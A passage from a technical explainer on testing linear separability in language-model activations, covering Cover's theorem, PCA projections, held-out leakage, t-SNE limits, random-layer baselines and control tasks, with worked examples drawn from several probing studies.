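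Small variance in most directions does not lower Cover's count of separable labellings. Suppose activations vary by about 1 unit in ten directions and by 0.001 in the other 4,086. Multiplying the small directions by 1,000 would make all the variances equal without changing which labellings are separable, because a classifier could divide its weights on those directions by 1,000. Cover's count for 4,096 dimensions therefore applies before and after the rescaling. However, a chance separation that relies on the small directions needs very large weights, so a penalty on the weights or limited numerical precision may prevent a classifier from finding it.

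Held-out accuracy is higher when the noise occupies fewer directions. If the noise in the earlier example occupied only 40 directions, 100 examples per group would give 97% accuracy instead of 79%. For this reason, researchers sometimes reduce the number of dimensions before fitting the classifier.

### Eleven models and six scientific topics

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, ran one of the largest separability tests on language models. They gave abstracts of scientific preprints to 11 models, ranging from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Mistral Small 3 (24 billion), and recorded the activation at the last input token in every layer. The abstracts came from computer science, electrical engineering and systems science, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics, and the researchers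 removed papers that belonged to more than one main category. The six topics form 15 pairs, and testing each pair in all 348 layers makes 5,220 tests.

For each test they fitted a support vector classifier with a penalty of C = 10^10, which is close to a hard margin. They counted a pair as separable if the classifier made no errors. Zero errors prove that a separating hyperplane exists, but a few errors do not quite prove that none exists, since the optimiser may have stopped before finding one.

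The study left out economics and quantitative finance, which had fewer than 4,000 abstracts each, because such small sets would be trivially separable in models with more than 4,000 dimensions. This reasoning is right for comparing the two small topics with each other in a model with 4,096 dimensions. But Cover's theorem depends on the total number of examples in both groups, so a topic with 4,000 abstracts is not automatically separable from one with 20,000.

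The appendix lists 20,000 abstracts for each of four topics, 16,764 for biology and 14,560 for electrical engineering, so a pair of topics has between 31,324 and 40,000 examples. Saglam and colleagues describe no held-out split for this test, and their criterion is whether a hyperplane separates the fitted points, so the accuracies appear to be measured on the same data used for fitting. They also report that a small number of directions, often under 10% of the total, account for nearly all the variance. This doesn't lower Cover's count, because the activations still span every dimension.

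The table gives each model's average accuracy over the 15 pairs at its best layer, and the number of separable pairs. The third column is 2(d + 1), the number of examples at which half of all labellings are separable.

| Model | Dimensions | 2(d + 1) | Accuracy | Separable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 5,120 | 10,242 | 100% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4,096 | 8,194 | 100% | 15 |
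| Mistral (7B) | 4,096 | 8,194 | 99.77% | 14 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 4,096 | 8,194 | 99.85% | 14 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 3,584 | 7,170 | 99.84% | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 3,072 | 6,146 | 99.77% | 14 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 2,304 | 4,610 | 99.70% | 13 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 3,202 | 98.70% | 8 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 1,280 | 2,562 | 98.17% | 5 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 1,024 | 2,050 | 97.53% | 0 |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 1,538 | 96.68% | 0 |

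Even the smallest pair has three times as many examples as the threshold for the largest model. If the points are in general position, fewer than one in 10^3,000 random labellings would be separable for that pair and model. The perfect separations are therefore not due to chance, even though the researchers seem to have measured them on the same data used to fit the hyperplanes. It is still unknown how well those hyperplanes would classify new abstracts.

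Saglam and colleagues also conclude that larger models separate the topics better, because spaces with more dimensions can capture more complex meaning. The evidence for this is weaker. Extra dimensions help a classifier fit its training data even if they contain only noise. With 40,000 examples and random labels, a least-squares linear classifier would be expected to get about 56% of its training examples right in 768 dimensions and about 65% in 5,120. GPT-2 Medium's 97.5% accuracy means roughly 900 errors in an average pair of topics, and a classifier with thousands more weights might fit many of those examples even if the larger model represented the topics no better.

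The number of separable pairs tracks a model's number of dimensions slightly more closely than its number of parameters. Gemma 2 9B has more parameters than Llama 3.1 8B but fewer dimensions, and it separates one fewer pair. Among the three models with 4,096 dimensions, GPT-J has the fewest parameters but a higher average accuracy than Mistral 7B. These differences are too small to be conclusive. A better comparison would use held-out abstracts and give every model the same number of dimensions. Researchers could also pad GPT-2's activations with random coordinates to 5,120 dimensions and check how much of the gap on the fitting data disappears.

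Two of the other findings can't be due to the number of dimensions. Separability increases towards the final layers, even though every layer of a given model has the same width. The pairs that fail also tend to be overlapping topics, especially computer science and electrical engineering. In four of the models, that was the only pair that failed.

### Manifold capacity

When accuracy is 100% at two layers, it can't show which layer keeps the groups further apart. Manifold capacity can still distinguish the layers because it depends on how many random dimensions are needed to separate the groups. If a researcher projects the activations onto a few random directions, two compact, distant groups will usually remain separable, while two barely separable groups will overlap. Chun and colleagues call the number of dimensions needed N* and define the capacity for two groups as α = 2/N*.

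Researchers can calculate N* without training a classifier. They first multiply each activation x by its label y, 1 or −1, which reverses the activations of one group. A hyperplane through the origin can separate the groups exactly when some vector w makes w·(yx) positive for every example. The weighted sums of the vectors yx, with non-negative weights, form a cone. Researchers draw a random vector from a standard normal distribution, find the closest point to it in the cone, and square that point's distance from the origin. The average over many draws is N*. A wide cone gives a large N* because few directions w are within 90 degrees of every vector in it.

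If all the vectors yx point the same way, the cone is a single ray. The origin is then the closest point in the cone to half of the random vectors, so N* is ½ and the capacity is 4. If 100 activations are all at right angles to one another, N* is 50 and the capacity is 0.04. Both sets are perfectly separable, but the perpendicular activations would be separable under any labelling, with the same low capacity. Adding examples can only widen the cone, so capacities are comparable only between samples of the same size, and shuffled labels provide a baseline.

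Chun and colleagues used the measure to follow Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a language model from Mistral AI, as it evaluated 256 nested logical expressions, such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)", one operation at a time. At each stage, they grouped the activations by the correct result of a particular operation. With 256 points and thousands of coordinates, any such grouping is separable, so a perfect fit would have been uninformative.

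In layer 20, the capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote down the result, then fell almost to the random baseline. It rose again, though less, when a later operation needed that result. A trained probe's accuracy stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two operations. The same pattern appeared when the model had to decide from a short description whether an applicant met a set of criteria. It also appeared in two other models on the logical expressions, though one of them solved every step correctly in only 66% of cases.

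Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model has retained the information, and high capacity as a sign that the information is ready for computation. The measurements support a difference in geometry, but calling the information "ready" claims more than that. Capacity depends on how well randomly chosen directions preserve the separation, whereas training can align a model's weights with the one direction that matters. A later layer might therefore still be able to use a result whose capacity has fallen to the baseline.

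## What changes when the activations are projected before the classifier is fitted?

Researchers often replace each activation with its coordinates along a few chosen directions and fit the classifier to those coordinates. With k coordinates, the classifier has only k + 1 parameters, so a perfect fit is informative with far fewer examples. By Cover's theorem, the classifier can separate half of all possible labellings of 2(k + 1) examples. That number is 34 for k = 16 and 130 for k = 64, compared with 8,194 for the full 4,096 coordinates.

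Without a projection, classifiers often fit the training data perfectly. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports linear support vector classifiers for six datasets in each of a model's 28 layers. The classifiers made no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases, but this count is approximate because the optimiser did not always converge.

### The procedure

After setting aside held-out examples, a researcher fits a linear support vector classifier to projected activations as follows:

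1. Compute the average training activation m and subtract it from every activation x.
2. Choose k directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, and make them the columns of a matrix V.
3. Replace each activation by its k coordinates, z = Vᵀ(x − m).
4. Fit a soft-margin support vector classifier to the training coordinates, which gives weights u and an offset c.
5. Compute u·z + c for the held-out examples, with the same m, V, u and c, and count how often its sign matches the label.

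Suppose m = (3, 2, 4) and the two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Subtracting m from the activation (5, 2, 7) gives (2, 0, 3), whose coordinates along the two directions are 2 and 2.4. If the fitted classifier has u = (1, −0.5) and c = −0.5, its score is 2 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, which puts the activation in the first group.

### Why success carries over to the full space and failure does not

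The boundary in the projection is also a hyperplane in the full space. Substituting the formula for z into u·z + c gives w·x + b, with

w = Vu and b = c − w·m

In the example, w = (1, −0.3, −0.4) and b = −1.3, and the score of (5, 2, 7) is again 5 − 0.6 − 2.8 − 1.3 = 0.3. If a classifier separates two groups in the projection, the corresponding w and b separate them in the full space. When the chosen directions are at right angles, w and u have the same length, so the margin is also the same.

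Two groups that are linearly separable in the full space may not be separable after projection. A classifier fitted to the projection can only use weights w that are combinations of the k chosen directions, while one fitted to the full space can use any w. If the first classifier fails, a w outside those combinations may still separate the groups, just as two objects that don't touch can have overlapping shadows. A negative result therefore applies only to the chosen directions and their combinations.

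### Choosing the directions

The most common projection method is principal component analysis (PCA), which does not use the labels. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first k components can leave out a lot of the variance. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) joined activations from three token positions into vectors of 10,752 numbers and kept 128 components, which accounted for 52.7% of the variance at layer 22.

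Random directions are also chosen without using the labels. In the earlier example, the two groups have means 4 units apart and noise of variance 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, and the best classifier tells them apart with 98% accuracy. Projecting onto k random directions multiplies the distance between the means by about √(k/4,096) but leaves the noise in each direction unchanged. With 64 directions, the means are about 0.5 apart and the best possible accuracy is 60%. Reaching 90% takes about 1,700 random directions. PCA does much better here because the difference between the means raises the variance along its own direction from 1 to 5. If there are enough examples to estimate the first component well, that component alone gives about 98% accuracy.

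Researchers can also take directions from the model itself. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. They measured how a small change in a layer's activation changes the final layer's activations at the same and later positions, then averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. Each row of W_U J is the direction for one token, where W_U is the matrix that converts final activations into token scores. The dot product of that direction with an activation estimates how strongly the activation inclines the model to produce the token, immediately or later.

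To test whether a model separates fictional scenarios from real ones, a researcher could project the activations onto the directions for "fictional" and "real". These directions are generally not at right angles, so Gurnee and colleagues use a matrix pseudoinverse to compute coordinates on a pair of them. Using the activation's dot products with the two directions instead would change the margin, but not which labellings a linear classifier can separate. The directions are computed without the category labels, though the method only covers concepts that correspond to single tokens.

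*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports how well the total probability the lens gave to certain sets of tokens predicted a model's behaviour. The researchers took their layers from the range Gurnee and colleagues had identified, 38% to 92% of the way through the network, so the choice did not depend on their labels. The lens turns its scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function, so this is not strictly a test of linear separability. Using the scores themselves would provide such a test.

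Finally, researchers can use the labels to choose directions, for example by taking the difference of means or the weights of a trained probe. These directions are the most likely to reveal a difference between the groups, but also to produce one by chance. The dependence on labels can be easy to overlook. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, trained a probe for every combination of colour and shape and then applied PCA to the probes' directions. With six colours and six shapes, their method would reduce 36 directions to 10 components. Although PCA ignores labels, these components depend on them because the probes were trained on labelled data.

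### Why principal components can miss a category

PCA ranks directions by variance, and the difference between two groups can account for very little of it. Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first two contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. The third is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The third coordinate separates the groups almost perfectly. But the first two principal components lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, so a classifier fitted to them does no better than chance, even though they capture 99.5% of the variance.

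Standardising the coordinates first would make the three variances equal, so PCA would no longer favour the noise. This doesn't help if the same noise affects many coordinates, because the shared noise still produces a direction of large variance.

Some evidence suggests that this problem occurs in language models. Saglam and colleagues found that abstracts that varied strongly along the later components for physics contained vocabulary from particular subfields, such as condensed matter and particle physics. Keeping only the leading components could preserve the difference between physics and biology but lose the difference between these two subfields. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of a concept's representation that a few Jacobian lens directions could reproduce typically contained only 6–7% of its variance. Yet this part had much more effect than the rest on which concept the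 model named.

The component that separates two groups can also change from layer to layer. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) compares a speech model's activations when it is mainly generating speech with its activations when it is mainly taking speech in. The first component separates the two groups in the early layers, but the second separates them more clearly in the deeper layers. A researcher who kept only the first component would wrongly conclude that the difference fades with depth.

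The first principal component may only reflect the length of the activations. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) checked for this at layer 12 by correlating the first component with length, and by repeating PCA after rescaling every activation to length 1. A straight line in a plot of the rescaled activations generally does not correspond to a hyperplane in the original activation space, because the rescaling factor differs between activations.

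### How many labellings can a plane separate?

Suppose a researcher projects 100 activations onto a plane chosen without the labels, and a straight line separates the two groups. If the points are in general position, the number of labellings that some line can separate is

2 × [C(99, 0) + C(99, 1) + C(99, 2)] = 2 × (1 + 99 + 4,851) = 9,902

There are 2^100 possible labellings, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so the chance that a random one is separable is about 8 in 10^27. Perfect separation in such a plane is therefore very strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations, even without held-out examples.

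If the researcher uses the labels to choose the plane, the same plot is no evidence that the model separates the two groups. For 100 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions, any labelling, even a random one, has a w for which w·x + b is exactly 1 for one group and −1 for the other. When projected onto any plane that contains the direction of w, the two groups fall on two parallel lines with a clear gap between them.

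The result depends on how many dimensions the researcher keeps as well as how they chose them. PCA on 100 activations gives at most 99 components with any variance. If the researcher keeps all 99, every labelling is again separable, even though PCA doesn't use the labels.

### Keeping the held-out examples separate

It is valid to use labels to choose directions if the researcher uses only the training examples and then measures accuracy on others. Choosing the direction with all the examples and splitting them afterwards inflates the measured accuracy. Suppose two groups of 100 activations contain only independent noise in 4,096 coordinates, so the true accuracy is 50%. A researcher computes the difference of means from all 200, projects the activations onto it, and then sets some aside as held-out data. Each held-out activation was included in its own group's mean, which shifts its score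 about 4.5 standard deviations in the direction of its label, so the apparent held-out accuracy is above 99.9%. With 1,000 examples per group, it is still about 92%.

Plots can have the same problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) plots 500 positive and 500 negative activations along the direction of a classifier trained on the same 1,000 activations. If the activations have several thousand coordinates, a classifier could separate them however they were labelled. The study's comparison between its 36 datasets is more informative because each has the same number of examples, so overfitting increases the separation in each by a similar amount.

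Fitting PCA to all the examples is a smaller error. If the labels are random, expected held-out accuracy remains 50%, because PCA does not use them. But the components also fit the held-out activations, especially when there are fewer examples than coordinates, so the score no longer measures performance on new data. Researchers should compute the mean, any standardisation and the components from the training part only, and repeat this for each split in cross-validation. For example, *PRISM* (2026) describes fitting both the scaling and a 128-component PCA to training data.

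Trying many planes also weakens a result. Pairing the first 64 principal components gives 2,016 planes. With 20 examples, a straight line in a plane can separate 382 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings, so if the labels are random, an average of 0.73 of the 2,016 planes will separate them perfectly. Over 29 layers there are 58,464 planes, and the average rises to 21. Someone who searches all of them and shows the best will therefore often show perfect separation even when the labels are random. With 100 examples, the average over all 58,464 planes is less than 10^−21, so the search is very unlikely to find perfect separation by chance, though it still raises imperfect scores.

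The Jacobian lens allows a much larger search, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives about 11 billion pairs of directions. With 40 examples and random labels, an average of about 16 of these pairs would separate the groups perfectly. A pair chosen because it separates the groups depends on the labels, even though the directions themselves don't.

Choosing the best layer can have a similar effect. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports each probe at the layer with the highest AUROC. Each test set has about 80 examples, so an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03, and the best of 33 such scores is likely to be a little too high. This makes small differences between layers unreliable, but it can't explain the full result, since the best scores on four datasets ranged from 0.904 to 1.

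### Studies that classify or plot projected activations

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, tested whether Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B separate rhetorical questions from questions that ask for information. At layers throughout both networks, they projected the last token's activations onto 64 principal components and fitted linear support vector classifiers to the result. From a dataset of 4,997 Twitter questions, they used 3,200 for training and 1,000 for testing. From a second dataset of 971 Reddit questions, they used 384 for training and 484 for testing.

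The support vector classifiers had AUROCs of about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter questions and 0.8 to 0.85 on the Reddit ones. The highest scores on Twitter came from intermediate layers. Logistic regression gave almost the same directions, with cosines close to 1. The cosine between the difference of means and the trained classifiers was mostly less than 0.7 on Twitter and about 0.5 on Reddit.

Both training sets have fewer examples than either model has coordinates, so a classifier in the full space could have fitted any labels. With 64 components, the threshold is 130 examples, and even the Reddit set, with 384, is far above it. The study applied a single PCA transformation to all the examples in each setting. If the test examples were also used to fit it, the scores are not strictly held-out, although the effect is probably small with 3,200 training examples.

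The scores show that the groups differ but still overlap along the fitted directions. It is unclear from the scores whether more components would separate the groups completely. Each dataset had its own components, so Yao and colleagues converted the weights back to the full space before comparing classifiers trained on different datasets.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested whether the activation at the end of a question predicts if Qwen3-1.7B will refuse to answer or give a wrong answer. The data contained 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers. Kazei used logistic regression on 16 principal components instead of a support vector classifier, fitted the standardisation and PCA only to the training part of each of five splits, and repeated the analysis with between 4 and 64 components.

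The last layer gave the best result, with an AUROC of 0.944 and a balanced accuracy of 87.4%. Kazei also used the labels to make a two-dimensional map, and checked it against a map made without labels from the first two principal components. A classifier on those two components had an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 73.2% for always predicting that the answer was wrong. The supervised map therefore did not create the separation.

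In the last layer, the difference of means lay almost entirely in the plane of the first two components. The probe's direction did not, and was 63 degrees from the difference of means. A plot of the first two components therefore shows where the groups' averages differ, but not the direction that best separates individual examples.

Kazei compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question, and pointed out that this comparison slightly favours the activations even if they contain no extra information. The activations did better by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, but by only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which was within the variation between splits.

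In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice prompts that asked for either the correct or the incorrect options. They added a token with no learned meaning to the end of each prompt and plotted its activation in Qwen-2.5-7B along two principal components. The two kinds of prompt were mixed at layer 1, clearly separated at layer 11 and less clearly at layer 27. Marks and Tegmark's PCA plots of true and false statements similarly depend on the layer.

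They then measured the separation within blocks of neighbouring coordinates, along both a random direction and the difference of means. Their measure was the average difference between paired prompts divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Using the difference of means inflates this measure because that direction is computed from the same examples. With 50 pairs and a block of 64 coordinates, noise alone would give a value of about 1.1 along the difference of means and about 0.1, positive or negative, along a random direction.

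Shuffled labels are a suitable baseline if the researcher recomputes the difference of means after each shuffle. Gao and colleagues shuffled the labels ten times as a control, and the scores stayed low in all layers, while the real labels produced a peak in the middle of the network. They used 50 training questions to choose layers 11 to 20 and kept those layers for the test questions, so the search over layers could not inflate the test results.

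### Why t-SNE and UMAP plots are not tests of linear separability

t-SNE and UMAP are methods for drawing many-dimensional data in two dimensions. They try to place points that are neighbours in the full space near one another in the plot. Unlike PCA, they do not compute each plotted coordinate as a weighted sum of the original ones, so a straight line in the plot does not correspond to a hyperplane in the full space.

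A t-SNE plot can show a linear separation that doesn't exist in the original activations. For example, if the activations form three tight clusters along a line, with one group in the middle cluster and the other group in the outer two, no hyperplane separates the groups. But t-SNE can arrange the clusters in a triangle, where a straight line separates the two groups.

The plot can also hide a real separation. In the example with 4,096 noisy coordinates and means 4 units apart, the squared distance between two members of the same group averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of about 181. The average for members of different groups is only 16 higher. An activation's nearest neighbours therefore come almost equally from both groups, so a plot based on neighbours will mix the groups, even though a hyperplane can classify 98% of new examples correctly.

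Aiersilan includes a t-SNE plot of true and false answers at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B and describes the clusters as distinct. The best linear probe on this dataset had an AUROC of 0.914, so it ranked about 9% of the pairs of true and false answers in the wrong order. Only the probe's score is evidence about linear separation. Saglam and colleagues left out low-dimensional plots because common projection methods distort the geometry.

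Researchers can instead use a numerical measure to describe how far apart two groups are. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, combined the held-out accuracy of a linear support vector classifier with a measure of the distance between clusters. The distance measure is zero when the clusters overlap completely, becomes more negative as they move apart, and is unaffected by the overall scale of the activations.

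## Did the model create the separation, or was it already in the input?

A probe with near-perfect held-out accuracy may only be detecting a difference that was already in the text, such as a word that appears in just one of the groups. To conclude that the model computed the category, a researcher has to show that the category is easier to decode from the activations than from the input.

### What a layer can and cannot add

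Every activation is a function of the input, so anything the activations reveal about a category was recoverable from the input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, express this with the data processing inequality. If Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the category, Y is the input and Z is a layer's activations, then the activations contain at most as much information about the category as the input does. For example, whether a photograph shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and whatever part of it a network's activations contain was already in the pixels.

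A layer can still change how easy the information is to read. In the XOR example, the extra coordinate x₁x₂ adds no information, yet it makes true and false statements linearly separable.

In a transformer, the inequality applies to the activations at all token positions together. At a single position, information can increase with depth because attention brings it in from other positions. The full stop at the end of a statement has the same embedding whether the statement is true or false, so a probe on that embedding can do no better than chance. If a probe at the same position reaches 98% accuracy by layer 15, the model may have worked out which statements are true, or attention may only have copied information from words that already distinguished the true statements from the false ones.

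### The experiments on image networks

Alain and Bengio followed this change of form through image classifiers by training a probe at each layer to predict the same labels as the network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error on held-out images was 99% at the input, 94% after the first of 16 blocks and 31% after the last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77%.

Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, so their probes had 256 inputs after the first block and 2,048 after the last. Some of the improvement may come from the extra inputs. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, which the number of inputs can't explain.

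Training pushes a classifier to make its classes linearly separable at the last layer, because the network's output is a linear classifier on that layer. Alain and Bengio describe separability in the earlier layers as a by-product. Their result therefore concerns the classes the network learned to predict. A category that a language model never has to predict, such as the truth of a statement, does not necessarily become more separable with depth.

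They also probed a small network for handwritten digits before training it. The random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, with the largest drop after the first ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Separability can therefore increase from one layer to the next without training.

### Why random layers can separate groups

Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, prove that a wide enough random layer does this for almost any data. Suppose two finite groups contain N points in total, all within distance R of the origin, and points from different groups are at least δ apart. Each neuron computes w·x + b and outputs zero if the result is negative, where w is a random direction and b is a random number between −R and R. The layer's outputs are linearly separable with probability at least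 1 − η if the number of neurons is at least

log(N/η) / p, where p = (δ²/8R²)^d / (8(d − 1))

and d is the number of input coordinates.

The proof orders the points by distance from the origin. In a wide enough layer, each point x probably has a neuron that is positive at x and zero at every point of the other group that is no farther out. The proof then builds a classifier by setting the weights on these neurons one at a time, starting with the innermost point. Each neuron's weight has the sign of its point's group and is large enough to outweigh the combined contribution of the neurons already set at that point. Neurons set later can't change the classification of x, because each contributes either zero or a value with the correct sign there. All other neurons get a weight of zero.

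The bound grows quickly with the number of coordinates. For four points with δ = 1 and R = 0.71, a 99% guarantee takes about 6,100 neurons in three dimensions and 450 million in ten. Ghosal and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on the extent of the data instead of the number of coordinates, but it can also be enormous. Both bounds are sufficient but not necessary, so far fewer neurons may be enough in practice.

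In the XOR example, one random neuron can be enough if the network also keeps the original coordinates, as the residual stream does. If the neuron has w = (1, −1) and b = 0, its output f is 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at the other three points. The score −x₁ + x₂ + 2f − ½ then equals ½ for both true statements and −½ for both false ones, although the neuron has not learned anything about truth. With f as a third coordinate, the four points do not all lie in one plane, so all 16 ways of labelling them are linearly separable. The theorem likewise covers any division of the points into two groups, whether or not the division is meaningful.

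### How a separation survives a transformer layer

A difference in the input can also persist through layers that don't use it. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a separation remains there unless a later addition cancels or obscures it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined whether a separation in the residual stream survives inside an MLP layer. In GPT-2 Small, the layer first multiplies the stream by a matrix that maps 768 coordinates to 3,072. The matrix has full rank, so this step preserves linear separability. The layer then applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, which could destroy that separability.

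They tested whether the nonlinear step roughly preserves the geometry of the activations:

(f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))·(f(xₖ) − f(xₗ)) ≈ λ(xᵢ − xⱼ)·(xₖ − xₗ)

Here x is an activation before the nonlinear step, λ is a positive constant, and f(x) is the part of the result that the layer's output matrix discards. On 250,000 sets of four activations per layer, the right-hand side explained about 80% or more of the variance in the left-hand side in every layer except the first.

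Makelov and colleagues prove that f preserves linear separability if this relation holds exactly. The weights of a support vector classifier are a combination of differences between activations, so the gap between the scores of two points from different groups is a combination of products like those on the right-hand side of the relation. Applying f multiplies every product by λ, so the gap stays positive. The measured relation is only approximate, so groups separated by a narrow margin could still become mixed.

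To test this directly, they also added a vector in a random direction to some residual stream activations and subtracted it from others. They then trained logistic regression on 1,600 examples to tell from the MLP's activations whether the vector had been added or subtracted. Mean accuracy was 99.6% when the vector was a tenth as long as a typical activation, 87% at a hundredth and 69% at a ten-thousandth. These accuracies depend on both how detectable the change was before the MLP and how much of it the MLP preserved. GPT-2 Small could not have learned to represent the direction, because it was random, but a classifier could still detect it in the MLP's activations.

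### Baselines

A researcher can fit the same classifier, with the same training and held-out examples, to representations that the trained layers did not produce. Four such baselines rule out different explanations.

Word counts are the simplest baseline. Each text becomes a list of how often each word occurs, often weighted so that common words count less (TF-IDF). *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes a probe for moral content that has to beat a TF-IDF classifier by at least 10 percentage points. If a classifier trained on word counts does as well as one trained on activations, the probe gives no evidence that the model computed the category. Other simple features, such as text length, are worth testing the same way. Word counts can also be too weak a baseline. A word-count classifier that has seen "Lyon" in training but not "Marseille" has no information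 about "Marseille", while a model's embeddings for the two cities are probably similar.

Using the embedding layer as the baseline removes this advantage, because it contains what the model learned about individual words but not what later layers do with them. The researcher should average the embeddings over the whole text. If every text ends in the same token, using only the last token's embedding would set the baseline at chance, and any later layer would then look like an improvement.

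Running the same probe on another model's sentence embeddings tests whether the separation is specific to the model under study. If a general-purpose text encoder separates the groups equally well, the separation isn't evidence of anything distinctive about that model. The category may still have been hard to read from the input, because both models may have computed it.

The fourth baseline is the same architecture with random weights. It measures how much separation comes from the network's structure and from attention mixing the tokens. Randomizing all the weights tests the effect of training as a whole, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the rest tests the effect of training on the layers above them.

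### How well random encoders perform

A linear probe for part of speech can be almost as accurate on layers with random weights as on trained layers. The probe predicts whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or one of several dozen other types. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested such probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that passes word embeddings through two layers of a recurrent network. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the first layer, 96.6% on the second, and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network with the same embeddings. Most words usually have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well if it can identify the word, and a random layer preserves the information needed to do that.

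The gap was larger when probes had to find the word that each word attaches to in the sentence's grammatical structure, a task that depends more on context. Probes reached about 80% on the untrained network and nearly 90% on ELMo's first layer.

Hewitt and Liang also describe a 2018 study by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman, who found that untrained networks almost matched trained ones at part-of-speech tagging. When Zhang and Bowman gave the probe much less training data, the trained networks did significantly better. Less training data covers fewer words, so the probe can't rely as much on memorising them.

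*No Training Required* (2019) reports similar results for whole sentences. Random encoders with 4,096 dimensions were competitive with trained ones on some probing tasks, and random recurrent networks captured word order. Saphra and Wiegreffe write in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that many badly designed probes from this period seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained representations.

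*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that random guessing is the wrong baseline because beating it doesn't show whether the model computed the information or it was already in the input. One experiment compares sentiment probes on BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, with probes on randomly reinitialised copies. Another measures how well a linear model can read spatial information from a pretrained model and from 100 copies with trained embeddings but random layers. The random layers made this information harder to read, and by their last layer the linear model explained about 38% of the variance. The pretrained model's result was about 25 standard deviations above the copies' average.

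A difference of 25 standard deviations means the random copies almost certainly couldn't have produced the result, but the gain may still be small if the copies' scores are close together. The study concludes that the model encodes space beyond what is in its embeddings. This comparison alone does not support that conclusion. The random layers lost some of the information in the embeddings, so a trained model that only preserved that information would also have beaten them. Comparing the trained model's score with the score on the embeddings would test the claim better.

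### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang were concerned that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. Their control task gives each distinct word one label, drawn at random in proportion to how often each real tag occurs. If "dog" gets the label "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test data is labelled an adverb. A probe can learn this task only by identifying words and memorising their labels, so it can only guess the labels of words that were absent from the training data.

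Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for part-of-speech tagging, in percent. The larger MLP has 1,000 hidden units, and the smaller one has far fewer.

| Representation | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Larger MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
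| ELMo, layer 1 | Smaller MLP | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the larger MLP were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP was much better at memorising random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The two probes also made different errors. The MLP often labelled names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it had combined separate cues for plurals and for names.

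The control task also helps to compare layers. A probe on ELMo's second layer is slightly less accurate than one on its first layer and barely more accurate than one on the untrained network. But control accuracy is also lower on the second layer, which means that words are harder to identify from it. A probe there must therefore rely more on something else, perhaps a representation of the part of speech itself.

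Linear probes can memorise too, as the 71.2% result shows. If each word has a fixed activation with 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels for up to 4,097 distinct words. Many datasets for two-group tests contain fewer distinct words.

High selectivity doesn't show that the model created the separation, because a probe can also be highly selective when the separation was entirely present in the input. The untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6 because real tags, unlike random ones, follow patterns in the trained embeddings. If nouns have similar embeddings, a probe can label a new noun correctly from its embedding alone.

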